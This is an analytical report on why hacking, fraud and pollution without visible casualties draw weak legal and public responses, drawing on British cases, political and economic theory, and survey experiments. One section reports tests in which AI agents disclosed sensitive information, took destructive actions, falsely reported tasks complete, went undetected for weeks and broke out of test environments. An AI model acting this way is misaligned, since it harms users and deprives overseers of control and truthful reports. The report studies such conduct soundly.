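# Why harms without casualties attract weak norms, and what that predicts for misconduct by AI agents

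## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Many people believe that governments police hacking, pollution and fraud lightly, and that the public is slow to condemn them, because these harms cause no visible deaths or injuries. This belief combines a descriptive claim, that such harms draw a weaker response than their size warrants, with a causal claim, that the lack of visible casualties explains the weak response. This report calls the causal claim the casualty explanation. A person can accept the descriptive claim and reject the causal one, since hackers might escape punishment simply because they are hard to find.

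The question now matters in practice because of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step human direction. The best-known incidents of 2026 were break-ins to computer systems. If the casualty explanation is right, the response to such incidents will probably stay weak until an agent visibly hurts someone.

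### A hack and a derailment

In late August 2025 attackers broke into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover's computer systems, and the company stopped production worldwide. Its main British plants were idle for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber incidents by their cost, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, which apparently makes it the most damaging cyber event in the country's history. The estimate comes from a model with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and depends on guesses about how fast production would recover. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff. The Centre saw no danger to life of the kind earlier attacks on health care had caused.

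Five years earlier, on 12 August 2020, a passenger train near Carmont in north-east Scotland hit stones that heavy rain had washed out of a drain, derailed and went off a bridge. The driver, the conductor and a passenger died, and the other six people aboard were injured. Two police forces and the rail regulator investigated together, according to *Rail company sentenced for fatal crash and Fatal Accident Inquiry decision*, a notice from Scotland's prosecution service (COPFS). The Rail Accident Investigation Branch ran a separate safety investigation. Network Rail, which owns the track, pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence. In September 2023 the judge, Lord Matthews, fined it £6.7 million, a third less than the £10 million he would have imposed after a trial. In October 2025 the regulator was still reporting on two of the safety recommendations (Stewart, 2025). A sheriff, a Scottish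 judge, issued the findings of a fatal accident inquiry only in November 2026 (Judiciary of Scotland, *FAI Determination Summaries*, 2026).

The British state responded to the hack mostly by helping the victim. Its guarantee of a £1.5 billion loan was unprecedented, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. The attackers have fared better than Network Rail. A loose group of cybercriminals claimed responsibility at first. Ten months passed before a New York Times story, which The Star also ran as *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), made public that investigators suspected Russian hackers. In late October 2026 the British government had still not named anyone, according to *росію підозрюють у масштабній кібератаці на Jaguar Land Rover* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН.

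People close to British security policy have remarked on the gap between responses to physical attacks and responses to hacks. *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover threatens to hit British economic growth* (2025), a comment from the defence think tank RUSI, imagined armed men holding the company's factory to ransom. It said the state would presumably have taken charge of security, negotiation and prosecution, whereas after a hack officials tend to sit in the room as observers. In *Keynote address to FT Cyber Resilience Summit 2025*, the security minister, Jarvis (2025), compared the damage to "hundreds of masked criminals turning up to dealerships across the country" and asked his audience to imagine the headlines. The *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) repeated the comparison almost word for word.

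Neither thought experiment isolates the effect of casualties. Jarvis's masked men break glass and steal cars but kill nobody. If the public would still react more strongly to them than to the hack, the difference comes from the visible break-in and the fear it causes, and a theory about deaths is too narrow. The armed men at the factory do threaten lives, but the police could also surround them, which alone would make a forceful response easier.

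The two real cases are not a clean comparison either. Network Rail was a known company within reach of a Scottish court, and it admitted guilt. Its fine was also unusual. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Network Rail Stonehaven fine unusually high* that it was the largest Network Rail had ever received for safety failings. The contrast illustrates the claim but cannot establish why the responses differed.

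### Four properties that tend to come together

Harm without casualties, or bloodless harm, is damage in which nobody sees an identifiable person die or get injured, even if deaths show up later in statistics. Air pollution, for example, counts as bloodless even though it kills people, because no doctor can tell which chimney killed a given patient.

Three other properties of harms are easy to confuse with the absence of casualties. A harm is diffuse when it is spread over so many people that each loses little or cannot tell what caused the loss. It is delayed when the damage appears long after the act. It is hard to trace when investigators cannot readily connect the damage to whoever caused it.

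Each of the four properties can occur without the others. An arsonist who burns down an empty warehouse in front of a camera does bloodless harm that is concentrated, immediate and easy to trace. A bank clerk who skims a penny from each of a million accounts takes £10,000 that no customer will miss, but the theft is easy to trace through the ledger. Asbestos has identifiable victims, but they fall ill decades after breathing in the fibres, by which time the employer may no longer exist. Dirty city air has all four properties. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover was bloodless and hard to trace, but it was immediate and only partly diffuse. The Cyber Monitoring Centre stressed that the attack had a single primary victim, unlike the WannaCry malware, which spread across many organisations.

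The properties tend to occur together for fairly ordinary reasons. Someone who does damage through a network is absent from the scene, which leaves neither a body nor a suspect. When losses are small, no single victim has much reason to look for the culprit, and the longer the harm is delayed, the more other possible causes there are. This overlap is the main obstacle to testing the casualty explanation, because comparing hacking with homicide changes several properties at once.

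### Three places where a response can be weak

A norm is a shared expectation that an act is wrong, backed by disapproval or punishment of those who do it. A norm is weak if it is vague, slow to form, or often broken without consequence. Norms about state hacking are a fair example. In late 2025 the German think tank Interface published an attempt to define when peacetime hacking by states becomes irresponsible, so the line was evidently still unclear. Uren (2025), in *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, called the effort commendable but doubted that the people who plan such operations care about norms.

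A "weak response" could mean light penalties in law, lax enforcement of that law, or little public condemnation.

Some laws explicitly make the penalty depend on casualties. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as amended in 2015, the maximum sentence for an unauthorised act that seriously damages the economy is fourteen years. It rises to life if the act causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious harm to life or health, or serious damage to national security.

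The law behind the Carmont case is different. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 the offence is creating a risk, so Network Rail had broken the law before anyone died. The drain was finished by January 2013 and departed from its design. Network Rail received notice of problems in 2012, 2013 and 2016, and nobody inspected the drain until May 2020, according to the Judiciary of Scotland's *HMA v Network Rail Infrastructure Ltd* (2023). The prosecution over the drain came after three deaths. Lord Matthews explained that the offence becomes "much more serious" when the risk turns into injury or death, and here the deaths greatly increased the penalty.

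Casualties probably make misconduct more likely to be detected, too. Few people outside a company will ever hear about a badly built drain, but after a fatal crash everybody knows that something went wrong, and several public bodies have a duty to find out what. Some of the apparent effect of casualties on punishment may therefore be an effect on detection.

Condemnation can also occur without enforcement. When Jarvis called the hack a brazen act of criminality, the government had not publicly identified a culprit. Such condemnation does not penalize an unknown attacker.

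### The expected sanction

Law and enforcement combine in a simple quantity. The expected sanction for an act is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the punishment:

expected sanction = p × S

Suppose two offences would each earn the offender £50,000. The first carries a fine of £1 million, but only 2% of offenders pay it, so the expected sanction is 0.02 × £1,000,000 = £20,000 and the offence is worth committing. The second carries a fine of £100,000 and 60% of offenders pay it, so the expected sanction is £60,000 and the offence is not worth committing, which means the harsher law deters less. To match the second offence's expected sanction, legislators would have to triple the first fine to £3 million, or investigators would have to triple the chance of punishment to 6%.

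The chance p is the product of the chances at several steps. Suppose victims notice half of all offences, police trace a fifth of those, prosecutors bring charges in two fifths of the traced cases, and courts convict in half of the charged ones. Then p = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02. This breakdown helps separate the rival accounts of weak responses, which place the problem at different steps. Poor tracing lowers the early factors. Good lawyers and political friends lower the later ones, and so might a prosecutor's feeling that nobody really got hurt.

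The formula assumes that offenders weigh averages, and it leaves out shame. S can also be misleading. Lord Matthews noted, for example, that taxpayers would pay Network Rail's fine. Where p is close to zero, as it may be for hackers sheltered by their own government, the maximum sentence hardly matters.

### Four explanations

The casualty explanation assumes that people react to victims they can see and name. Lord Matthews read out the names of the dead and the survivors a second time because, he said, "they lie at the heart of this case". If this explanation is right, people should react strongly when identifiable people die, but weakly when the same number of deaths is known only as a statistical estimate. They should also react weakly to harm without casualties, even when everyone knows who caused it.

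The tracing explanation is that responses are weak because authorities cannot punish someone they cannot find, and the public has trouble staying angry at an unidentified culprit. It requires no assumptions about how people react to victims. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the view of Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, that the attackers disguised sabotage as ordinary crime and so created enough doubt to limit a geopolitical response. She inferred Russian involvement from the apparent lack of a ransom demand, the timing and the novel software, but the company's security chief at the time did not confirm it. If tracing is what matters, the response should harden after a confident public attribution. Officials stayed silent for four months after the New York Times story, but this is weak evidence against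 the explanation because a newspaper's attribution does not commit a government.

According to the power explanation, offences go unpunished when the offenders are strong and the victims are weak or scattered. The two British cases fit this badly. Network Rail, a large state-owned company, received a record fine over the deaths and injuries of nine people who had no organisation representing them. Jaguar Land Rover is one of the country's largest manufacturers, yet nobody was held accountable for the hack that harmed it. The explanation fits the hack only if the relevant power is a foreign state's.

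The remaining explanation is that people's response is proportionate, because bloodless harm really is less grave than death. Lord Matthews took roughly this view of property when he said that the pictures of the wrecked train "were only of machines", whose loss "pales into insignificance" beside the loss of life. If he is right, a mild response to fraud or hacking needs no remedy. But a proportionate response should still grow with the damage, and sufficiently large damage should draw a stronger response than a small number of deaths. British transport planners value the prevention of one death at roughly £2 million, and at that rate £1.9 billion corresponds to about 950 deaths. A defender of proportionality can reply that the rate was never meant for such sums, and that a factory can make up lost output later while nobody can bring back a dead conductor. Both replies have some force, but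 it is less clear that they can account for a factor of several hundred.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

The useful comparisons vary one thing and hold most others fixed. For four such comparisons, the table lists what each explanation would predict if it were the whole explanation. One of the comparisons involves a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

| Comparison | Casualties | Tracing | Power | Proportionality |
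|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two known offenders of equal standing cause equal numbers of deaths, one visibly and one only in statistics | Milder response to the statistical deaths | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Police identify a lone hacker on the first day | Response still weak | Response strong | Response strong | Response in line with the loss |
| A bank defrauds scattered customers, and a clerk defrauds the bank of the same sum | Both responses weak | No difference if both are equally easy to trace | Clerk fares worse | No difference |
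| The same negligence causes a fatal derailment and a near miss that the regulator hears about | Near miss draws little response | No difference | No difference | Near miss draws a milder response, scaled to the risk |

The casualties and proportionality accounts are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both predict a stronger response to a visible death than to a stolen sum of money. The case in the first row can separate them. If people knew that a factory's emissions had killed thirty residents, and still reacted less strongly than they did to a crash that killed thirty passengers, a judgement about gravity could not explain the difference.

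Researchers can test these comparisons with experiments, enforcement records and the histories of particular rules. An experiment can change one detail of a story and leave the rest alone, but it measures how strongly readers condemn the conduct, which may have little to do with what prosecutors do. Enforcement records show real decisions, though only about offences that someone noticed, so they understate the problem that the tracing explanation describes. The histories of particular rules show whether laws followed deaths, but they are prone to selection because people remember the disasters that led to laws and forget the ones that didn't. A fair test needs to include those forgotten disasters and the rules that were adopted without any deaths.

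Much misconduct by AI agents, meaning actions that the user, the developer or the law did not permit, causes no casualties and can be hard to notice, which is an unusual combination. In the tests behind *Agents of Chaos*, agents disclosed sensitive information, carried out destructive actions on computer systems, and in several cases reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted them. Such false reports make misconduct less likely to be noticed, as does stealth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* quotes an OpenAI executive, Dean Ball, on agents that operated "undetected for weeks" in a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That breach was a breakout, an incident in which an AI agent leaves its test environment or acts on outside systems without permission.

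Once someone discovers that an agent has broken out of a laboratory's own tests, however, the company responsible is usually easy to identify. If difficulty in tracing harm were the only reason for weak norms, the response should then be strong. If the only reason were the lack of casualties or the power of those responsible, the response should be weak, since nobody was hurt and the developers are among the richest companies in the world. Breakouts at large laboratories can therefore test the tracing explanation, but they cannot distinguish the casualties explanation from the power explanation. That would require similar misconduct by the agents of small firms and private users, who lack such influence.

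## Theories of why harm without casualties draws a weaker response

Political scientists arrived at a version of the casualty explanation while asking why some activists succeed and others fail. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) studies transnational advocacy networks, loose alliances of local groups, charities, churches, journalists and sympathetic officials who press governments from abroad. These networks have little money and cannot use force, so they work largely by shaming and need a story that moves strangers. Keck and Sikkink found that the most successful campaigns concerned "bodily harm to vulnerable individuals" or legal equality of opportunity, as in the fight against apartheid. Campaigns about bodily harm did especially well when a short and clear causal chain led to a culprit.

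### Bodily harm and a short causal chain

A torturer harms the victim directly. The general who commands the prison is one step further removed, but most people accept that commanders are responsible for what their soldiers do. Activists persuaded the public that the World Bank was responsible for damage from projects it funded. They had more trouble blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger in countries that borrowed from it, because secret negotiations, budget cuts and food prices all came between the loan and the hunger.

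If Keck and Sikkink's thesis is right, a campaign should do best when the harm is bodily and a short causal chain links it to whoever is responsible. Air pollution injures people but has a long chain, and embezzlement by someone the auditors have already named has a very short chain but injures nobody, so both should draw a weaker response than torture does. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover meets neither condition. Because the thesis combines the casualty explanation with the tracing explanation, it cannot be used to choose between them. The casualty explanation also has trouble accounting for the equality campaigns, because a law that bars people from voting does not in itself physically injure anyone.

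Some of the better evidence comes from Lisa Sundstrom's work on Russian activists. According to E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War*, groups for soldiers' and women's rights had far more success when they complained of physical abuse than when they complained of militarism or discrimination, even if they wanted identical policies. Few other comparisons hold the policy fixed. But Russians already accepted a norm against physical abuse, and they did not all accept norms against militarism or discrimination. Sundstrom's result could therefore reflect either a stronger response to bodily harm or the norms that were already in place.

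### Deaths that drew no campaign

In *Merchants of Morality*, the political scientist Clifford Bob disputes the idea that the world's attention follows suffering. The war that resumed in southern Sudan in 1983 killed an estimated 2 million people but attracted little notice abroad. In 1999 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, reportedly said the human rights situation there was "not marketable to the American people". Interest grew once Christian organisations began buying slaves' freedom and foreign oil companies moved in. During a separatist war on the island of Bougainville that killed 15,000 people, about a tenth of the population, the government of Papua New Guinea let foreign journalists in only under guard.

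The casualty explanation concerns deaths that people see, so Bougainville does not count much against it. Sudan is harder for it to explain, because the death toll was public and American officials evidently knew about it.

Bob's account of the Ogoni, a minority in Nigeria's oil region, suggests that having a well-known company to blame can matter more than deaths in attracting outside support. In the early 1990s Ogoni leaders asked Greenpeace and Amnesty International for help over political representation and oil revenue, and both turned them down. The leaders then centred their case on pollution by Shell, which Europeans and Americans knew from their local petrol stations, and Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club soon joined them. Human rights groups took notice only later, when the government's repression became harsh.

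In a later article, *New Human Rights Issues*, Bob (2009) argues that whether a grievance becomes an international cause depends largely on endorsement by gatekeepers, a few large organisations with limited staff that prefer causes that fit their existing mission. For a long time they neglected the Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, who number about 160 million in India alone. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, makes a similar point about weapons. Since the early 1990s campaigners have won bans on several, but at least as many comparable weapons have escaped condemnation. All weapons injure people, so bodily harm cannot explain which ones campaigners chose. Carpenter attributes the choice to decisions inside the best-connected organisations.

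A campaign's opponents can also claim to be protecting the vulnerable from bodily harm. In Bob's example, opponents of new reproductive rights invoke the right to life. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) describes how conservative networks have copied the methods of liberal ones. One of these conservative networks, CitizenGo, has 18 million members. When both sides can point to a victim, the presence of a victim does not predict which side will win.

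Richard Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, reviewed Keck and Sikkink's book and six others and found successes on issues with few visible casualties. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War influenced Soviet policy on missile defence in the hope of preventing a war that never happened. Transparency International made progress against corruption by building coalitions with governments, while avoiding exposés. Price also stresses that a new norm spreads more easily when campaigners can attach it to one people already hold, which he calls grafting. The norm against extrajudicial killing spread quickly because governments had already agreed to the human rights standards behind it.

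Grafting could also explain Keck and Sikkink's result. Every society forbids killing, so a campaign about deaths can appeal to an existing norm. A campaign about hacking has to persuade people that breaking into a computer is like breaking into a house. The British security minister attempted roughly this when he compared hackers with masked criminals at car dealerships. If Price is right, strong norms should form fairly quickly against harms without casualties that resemble burglary or theft, but not against those with no old counterpart.

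Price adds that campaigns need a target that cares about its reputation, which probably describes a developer that sells AI agents to the public but not a criminal gang. He also argues that researchers have studied too few failed campaigns, although he credits Keck and Sikkink with looking at some. Their thesis describes a plausible tendency, but its strength is unknown without a proper count of failed campaigns over bodily harm.

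### Victims with and without a face

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) may help explain why bodily harm moves people more than other harm. Schein and Gray argue that people condemn an act in proportion to how far it breaks a norm, how much bad feeling it arouses and how much harm they perceive in it. They define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to another mind, the vulnerable "patient". They treat it as a matter of degree and perception, so two people can watch the same act and see different amounts of harm.

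The theory describes two processes. In dyadic comparison, people compare an act that breaks a norm with a mental template of an agent hurting a patient. Closer matches yield firmer judgements, according to SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post by psychologists who defend the theory. Murder matches almost perfectly. Hacking a carmaker is a poor match because the victim is a company, which cannot feel pain. A polluting factory has victims who suffer, but it is an imperfect match because its manager wants only to make steel, not to hurt them. In dyadic completion, people who already feel that an act is wrong infer that it has a victim.

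When an AI agent breaks into a server, the act may not fit the template, because observers may doubt that software intends anything and a server doesn't suffer. The theory therefore predicts mild condemnation, unless people see a careless developer as the wrongdoer or come to see the software itself as a schemer.

A victim can fit the template without being physically injured, however. A pensioner who has lost her savings to a swindler is a suffering patient, so dyadic morality predicts that people will condemn the swindler harshly once they have met her. If the theory is right, the casualty explanation is too narrow, because condemnation depends on whether people can picture a victim's suffering.

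Completion also makes the theory hard to refute. If people strongly condemn a bloodless act, a defender can say that they must have perceived a victim. To rule this out, researchers have to measure perceived harm separately from condemnation, as some have tried to do. Critics writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) doubt that all of morality reduces to harm. They cite pluralist rivals such as moral foundations theory, which treats fairness and loyalty as moral concerns in their own right. On a pluralist view, people can condemn fraud as cheating without picturing anyone's suffering, so a weak response to fraud would need some other cause.

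The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *"If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act"* (2007) that feelings drive most of our reactions, and that they respond much more to individuals than to quantities. In one version of this idea, concern rises more and more slowly as the number of victims grows. If the felt weight of a disaster is the square root of the number of deaths, for example, one death weighs 1, a hundred deaths weigh 10 and ten thousand weigh 100. Each of the ten thousand then counts for a hundredth as much as a single victim. In a bleaker version, concern falls as the number grows.

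Slovic was writing about genocide, so his theory predicts numbness towards harms with casualties as well. It fits Sudan better than the casualty explanation. It also covers pollution and other damage that builds up over decades, which the literary scholar Rob Nixon calls slow violence, because the public mainly encounters such harm as a statistic. Slovic concluded that nobody should rely on feelings to prompt a response, and that societies need laws and institutions that commit them in advance to act.

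### Who has a reason to act

People who do feel wronged often do nothing about it, and economists have an explanation that doesn't involve feelings at all. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), pointed out that when a group wins a lawsuit or a new law, every member benefits, including those who did not help. Say that the victims together lose L, that one victim bears a share s of the loss, and that an action that would recover all of it costs C. She will pay for the action by herself only if

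s × L > C

When L is far larger than C, the group would gain a great deal from acting, but s × L may still be too small to make acting worthwhile for any one victim. Each victim does better by waiting for somebody else to act. Olson allowed for exceptions. One member may have a large enough stake to act for everyone, a small group may notice who is shirking, and an organisation may offer benefits only to its members, such as cheap insurance.

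If Olson is right, the response to a harm depends on how concentrated it is. A harm to one big company should draw a strong response even if nobody dies, and a diffuse harm should draw a weak one even if it kills people. The cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover fits reasonably well, since the company was well placed to ask for help and got a large loan guarantee. Nobody punished the attackers, but that is because they were hard to trace.

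A well-known problem with the theory is that it predicts too little activism. Millions of people belong to environmental groups and will never get back what they pay in subscriptions. They join out of anger, duty or a wish for company, so explaining activism still requires psychology. A death may matter because it makes people angry enough to act whether or not they gain by it.

James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), also considered who would pay for a rule. His grid sorts policies by whether their benefits and costs are each concentrated on a few people or spread thinly over many.

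| | A few people bear the costs | Many people share the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people get the benefits** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Client politics: the few quietly get what they want, as airlines did when regulators limited competition |
| **Many people share the benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: the few resist, and usually win unless somebody rouses the public, as with car safety and clean air | Majoritarian politics: the rule passes if most people think it is worth the money, as with state pensions |

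Rules against pollution and consumer fraud mostly belong in the bottom left cell. They need an entrepreneur, in Wilson's sense of a person who speaks for a public that has not organised itself, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. A disaster makes the entrepreneur's job much easier, so deaths can substitute for organisation. But a leaked memo or a financial scandal could have the same effect, so Wilson's theory, unlike the casualty explanation, allows for strict rules without any deaths.

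### A million people who lose $10 and one who loses $10 million

A payments company could take $10 million it has no right to by adding a false $10 fee to the accounts of a million customers, or by withholding $10 million from a single supplier. The culprit, the sum and the intent are the same in both cases. In both, anyone with access to the accounts can trace the money, and nobody is physically hurt.

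Suppose a lawsuit costs $200,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. The supplier can expect to gain 0.6 × $10,000,000 − $200,000 = $5.8 million, so it sues. A customer can expect to recover $6, which is less than a $30 filing fee at a small claims court. As the American judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

A class action, in which one set of lawyers represents all the customers, can fix part of this. If the lawyers take a quarter of any award, a 60% chance of earning $2.5 million is worth $1.5 million to them, and they will sue if the case costs them less. Each customer can then claim $7.50. If only one in ten files a claim and the court lets the company keep the rest, the company pays $2.5 million to the lawyers and $750,000 to customers. Its expected sanction is 0.6 × $3.25 million = $1.95 million, compared with $6 million for cheating the supplier.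 Neither is enough to deter a theft of $10 million, because an offender who sometimes escapes and otherwise only repays the money still profits on average. In the United States, customers may not be able to bring a class action at all. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011, in a dispute over a $30.22 charge, that a phone company could hold customers to a contract that barred class actions.

The same applies to lobbying. Suppose a $500,000 campaign would make a law forcing the company to repay the $10 million 20 percentage points more likely. That is worth $2 million to the supplier, who pays for the campaign. It is also worth $2 million to the customers, but only $2 to each, and most of them will not write a letter for $2. The company lobbies against the law in both cases because it has the same $10 million to defend. Legislators therefore hear from both sides when the supplier is the victim, but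 mainly from the company when the customers are.

The press's response is harder to predict. The supplier has a name, a building and employees who may lose their jobs, and it will call the newspapers itself, while most of the customers never notice the fee. But a story about a million customers has up to a million interested readers, so a reporter who learns of the fee has good reason to publish. The reporter would probably open with the one customer whose rent payment failed because of the missing $10, as we would expect from Schein and Gray's theory.

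Now suppose that the failed payment was for insulin, and that the customer died. The total amount of money lost has hardly changed, but a family now has a large stake in a lawsuit, a prosecutor has a possible homicide, and newspapers have a named victim to write about. A death is always a concentrated loss, even when the act that caused it also did slight harm to a million people. Olson's point about concentrated losses may therefore explain part of the stronger response to casualties, without any special horror of bloodshed.

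### The case for a weaker response

The weak response could also be justified, rather than a failure of feeling or of organisation as in the theories so far. The most basic argument for this is that nobody can compensate the dead. A court can return stolen money with interest and leave the victim about as well off as before. Workers in dangerous jobs accept money for small risks of death, but hardly anyone would sell their life. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on preventing deaths and to rely more on repayment when the only loss is money.

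Enforcement is also expensive. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that trying to punish every offence would cost a society more in police and prisons than the offences themselves do. Spending $5,000 to solve a $10 theft, for example, leaves society poorer. Theft also moves money from one person to another, whereas a death is a loss with no matching gain.

Severe penalties for offences without casualties can even endanger lives. If hacking into a hospital carried the same sentence as killing its patients, a hacker already inside the network would have no legal reason to stop. George Stigler made this point about penalties in general in 1970, calling the principle marginal deterrence. Britain's Computer Misuse Act follows it by reserving life sentences for acts that endanger people or national security.

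This is a good case for a weaker response per offence, but it supports much less than it seems to. Money can be repaid only if somebody catches the offender while he still has it. If 2% of offenders pay, and each returns exactly what he took, the victims recover 2% of their losses. For the expected sanction to equal the harm, each of those offenders would have to pay fifty times what he took. The argument from repayment is therefore strongest where enforcement is already good. The argument from investigation costs depends on what an investigator counts as one offence, since $5,000 is a lot to spend on one false fee but very little on a million of them. Unlike a theft, the attack on Jaguar Land Rover mostly destroyed output without enriching anybody.

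Under standard economic assumptions, stealing $10 from each of a million people can do more harm than stealing $10 million from one person. This weakens another possible defense of the weaker response, that one ruined person suffers more than a million who barely notice. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, which makes the welfare loss from a theft equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of wealth before the theft to wealth after it. Someone with $12 million who loses $10 million suffers a loss of ln(6), or about 1.8 units. Someone with $50,000 who loses $10 suffers a loss of about 0.0002 units, so a million such people lose about 200 units in total. The diffuse theft is more than a hundred times worse by this measure, because anyone with $10 million to lose is rich and values each dollar less.

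Large financial losses can also shorten lives. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), followed men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Their death rate in the following year was 50% to 100% higher than expected, and it was still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If that excess lasted, a man who lost his job at forty would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. A thousand such layoffs would take away 1,000 to 1,500 years of life, as much as the deaths of 25 to 38 forty-year-olds with forty years left to live. These were senior workers in a depressed region, so the estimate may not apply to workers laid off by a British car supplier after a hack. Still, a harm that looks purely financial can cause deaths that no coroner will link to it.

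Finally, small harms add up. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases a victim's pain imperceptibly, but who together inflict agony. Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects when it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. False fees have the same structure. If forty companies each take $10 a month from the same customer, she loses $4,800 a year, but a prosecutor who weighs each fee separately will have a sound reason to decline all 480 cases.

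## Experiments and surveys on how people judge harm without casualties

In most experiments that randomly assign people to see the same kind of incident with or without deaths, the incident is a cyberattack, because political scientists wanted to know when voters would demand military retaliation for a hack.

### A derailed train and stolen card details

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed staged television news reports to 1,848 adults in the United States, Britain and Israel. In one film a cyberattack derailed a train, killing seven passengers and injuring ten. In another, a cyberattack on the railway's headquarters let the attackers steal tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Two more films showed the same outcomes after a conventional attack, and a control group saw no film. Everybody then rated, from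 1 to 6, how far they supported cyber strikes and missile strikes against the attacker's military and civilian targets. These were the average ratings:

| | Seven deaths | Card theft |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Conventional attack | 3.42 | 3.23 |

After adjusting for politics, gender and other traits, the researchers found that support was 0.39 points lower after the bloodless cyberattack than after the deadly conventional attack. After the deadly cyberattack, it was only 0.15 points lower than after the conventional attack, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.079). They concluded that cyberterrorism has a lethality threshold, meaning that it provokes the public as much as conventional terrorism does only if it kills people.

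Shandler and colleagues' figures seem to support a weaker claim. Deaths raised the average rating by 0.24 points after a cyberattack and by 0.19 points after a conventional one, which is nearly the same. Across all the films, support was 0.21 points lower when no one died and 0.19 points lower when the attacker used a computer. That looks more like two separate reductions of similar size than a threshold that applies only to cyberattacks, and the casualty explanation accounts for only the first reduction.

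Both discounts are small. Each step to the right on a seven-point scale of political views raised support by about 0.25 points, slightly more than the deaths did. Among the American respondents, none of the differences between films was statistically significant. The gap between the deadly conventional attack and the bloodless cyberattack was largest among Israelis, at 0.63 points.

The films also differ in more than the number of deaths. One shows a wrecked train, and the other shows a theft from many passengers, most of whom would probably get their money back from their banks. Shandler and colleagues suggest that cyberattacks may need "a physically destructive element" to provoke people, which is a different explanation from one based on deaths. A film in which hackers derail an empty freight train could have been used to test which explanation is right.

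The control group supported retaliation about as strongly (3.33) as people who had watched a film of a deadly attack. A follow-up with 737 new respondents found that people who saw no film were picturing an attack with many deaths. So an attack without casualties may draw a mild response partly because it is less bad than what people imagine when they hear the word "attack".

Shandler and colleagues argue that attacks increase the demand for revenge by making people angry. Watching a film about a cyberattack raised anger by 0.658 points compared with seeing no film, and each extra point of anger was associated with 0.153 points more support for strikes. The effect through anger is therefore 0.658 × 0.153 ≈ 0.10 points. The same calculation for conventional attacks gives 0.910 × 0.120 ≈ 0.11.

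This result is limited evidence about the effect of casualties, because it compares people who saw a film with people who did not. Anger averaged 2.21 after the deadly cyberattack and 1.82 after the bloodless one. If the same coefficient applies, that difference accounts for 0.39 × 0.153 ≈ 0.06 points, about a quarter of the gap in support between those two films. The researchers also did not assign anger at random, so people already inclined to retaliate may have been angrier.

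### Airstrikes, sanctions and billions of dollars

In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das (2017) described different versions of a Russian cyberattack to 2,000 Americans. In some versions, the hackers caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants that killed hundreds or thousands of people. In others, they drained $3 billion or $30 billion from savings accounts. The deaths raised support for airstrikes against Russia by about 32%, by far the largest effect in the experiment, but did not affect support for economic sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack.

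Support for sanctions was high whatever the attack did, at 76% of independents, 81% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats, which left little room for deaths to raise it. Respondents who read about stolen savings evidently cared, although they were less willing to bomb a nuclear-armed country over it. The scenarios have the same flaw as the films, but it is worse here because a meltdown is terrifying for reasons that have little to do with the death toll.

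Multiplying the damage by ten, whether in deaths or in dollars, raised support for airstrikes by only about 4%, which just missed statistical significance. This is roughly what Slovic's theory of numbed feelings would predict, and it counts somewhat against the idea that people respond in proportion to harm.

Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider then surveyed almost 1,100 Americans about attacks that had the same death toll but used different weapons, and described the results in an article on the political science site Good Authority. After a conventional attack that killed thousands of Americans, 55% of respondents supported airstrikes in return, compared with 42% after a cyberattack that killed thousands. Casualties can't explain this 13-point gap, because the attacks were equally deadly. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people cannot yet imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 9/11, that the attackers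 are harder to identify, that the victims would die days later, and that a cyberattack lacks the visible bombs that frighten people.

Their result seems to contradict the lethality threshold. But in the train experiment, the deadly cyberattack also drew slightly less support than the deadly conventional attack, and that experiment may have been too small to confirm a gap of that size.

Americans also judge hacking leniently when their own side does it. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) report a January 2023 survey in which 1,046 adults compared hypothetical military strikes that differed in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Deaths affected their choices most, but they preferred cyberattacks to every other weapon even when deaths and effectiveness were the same.

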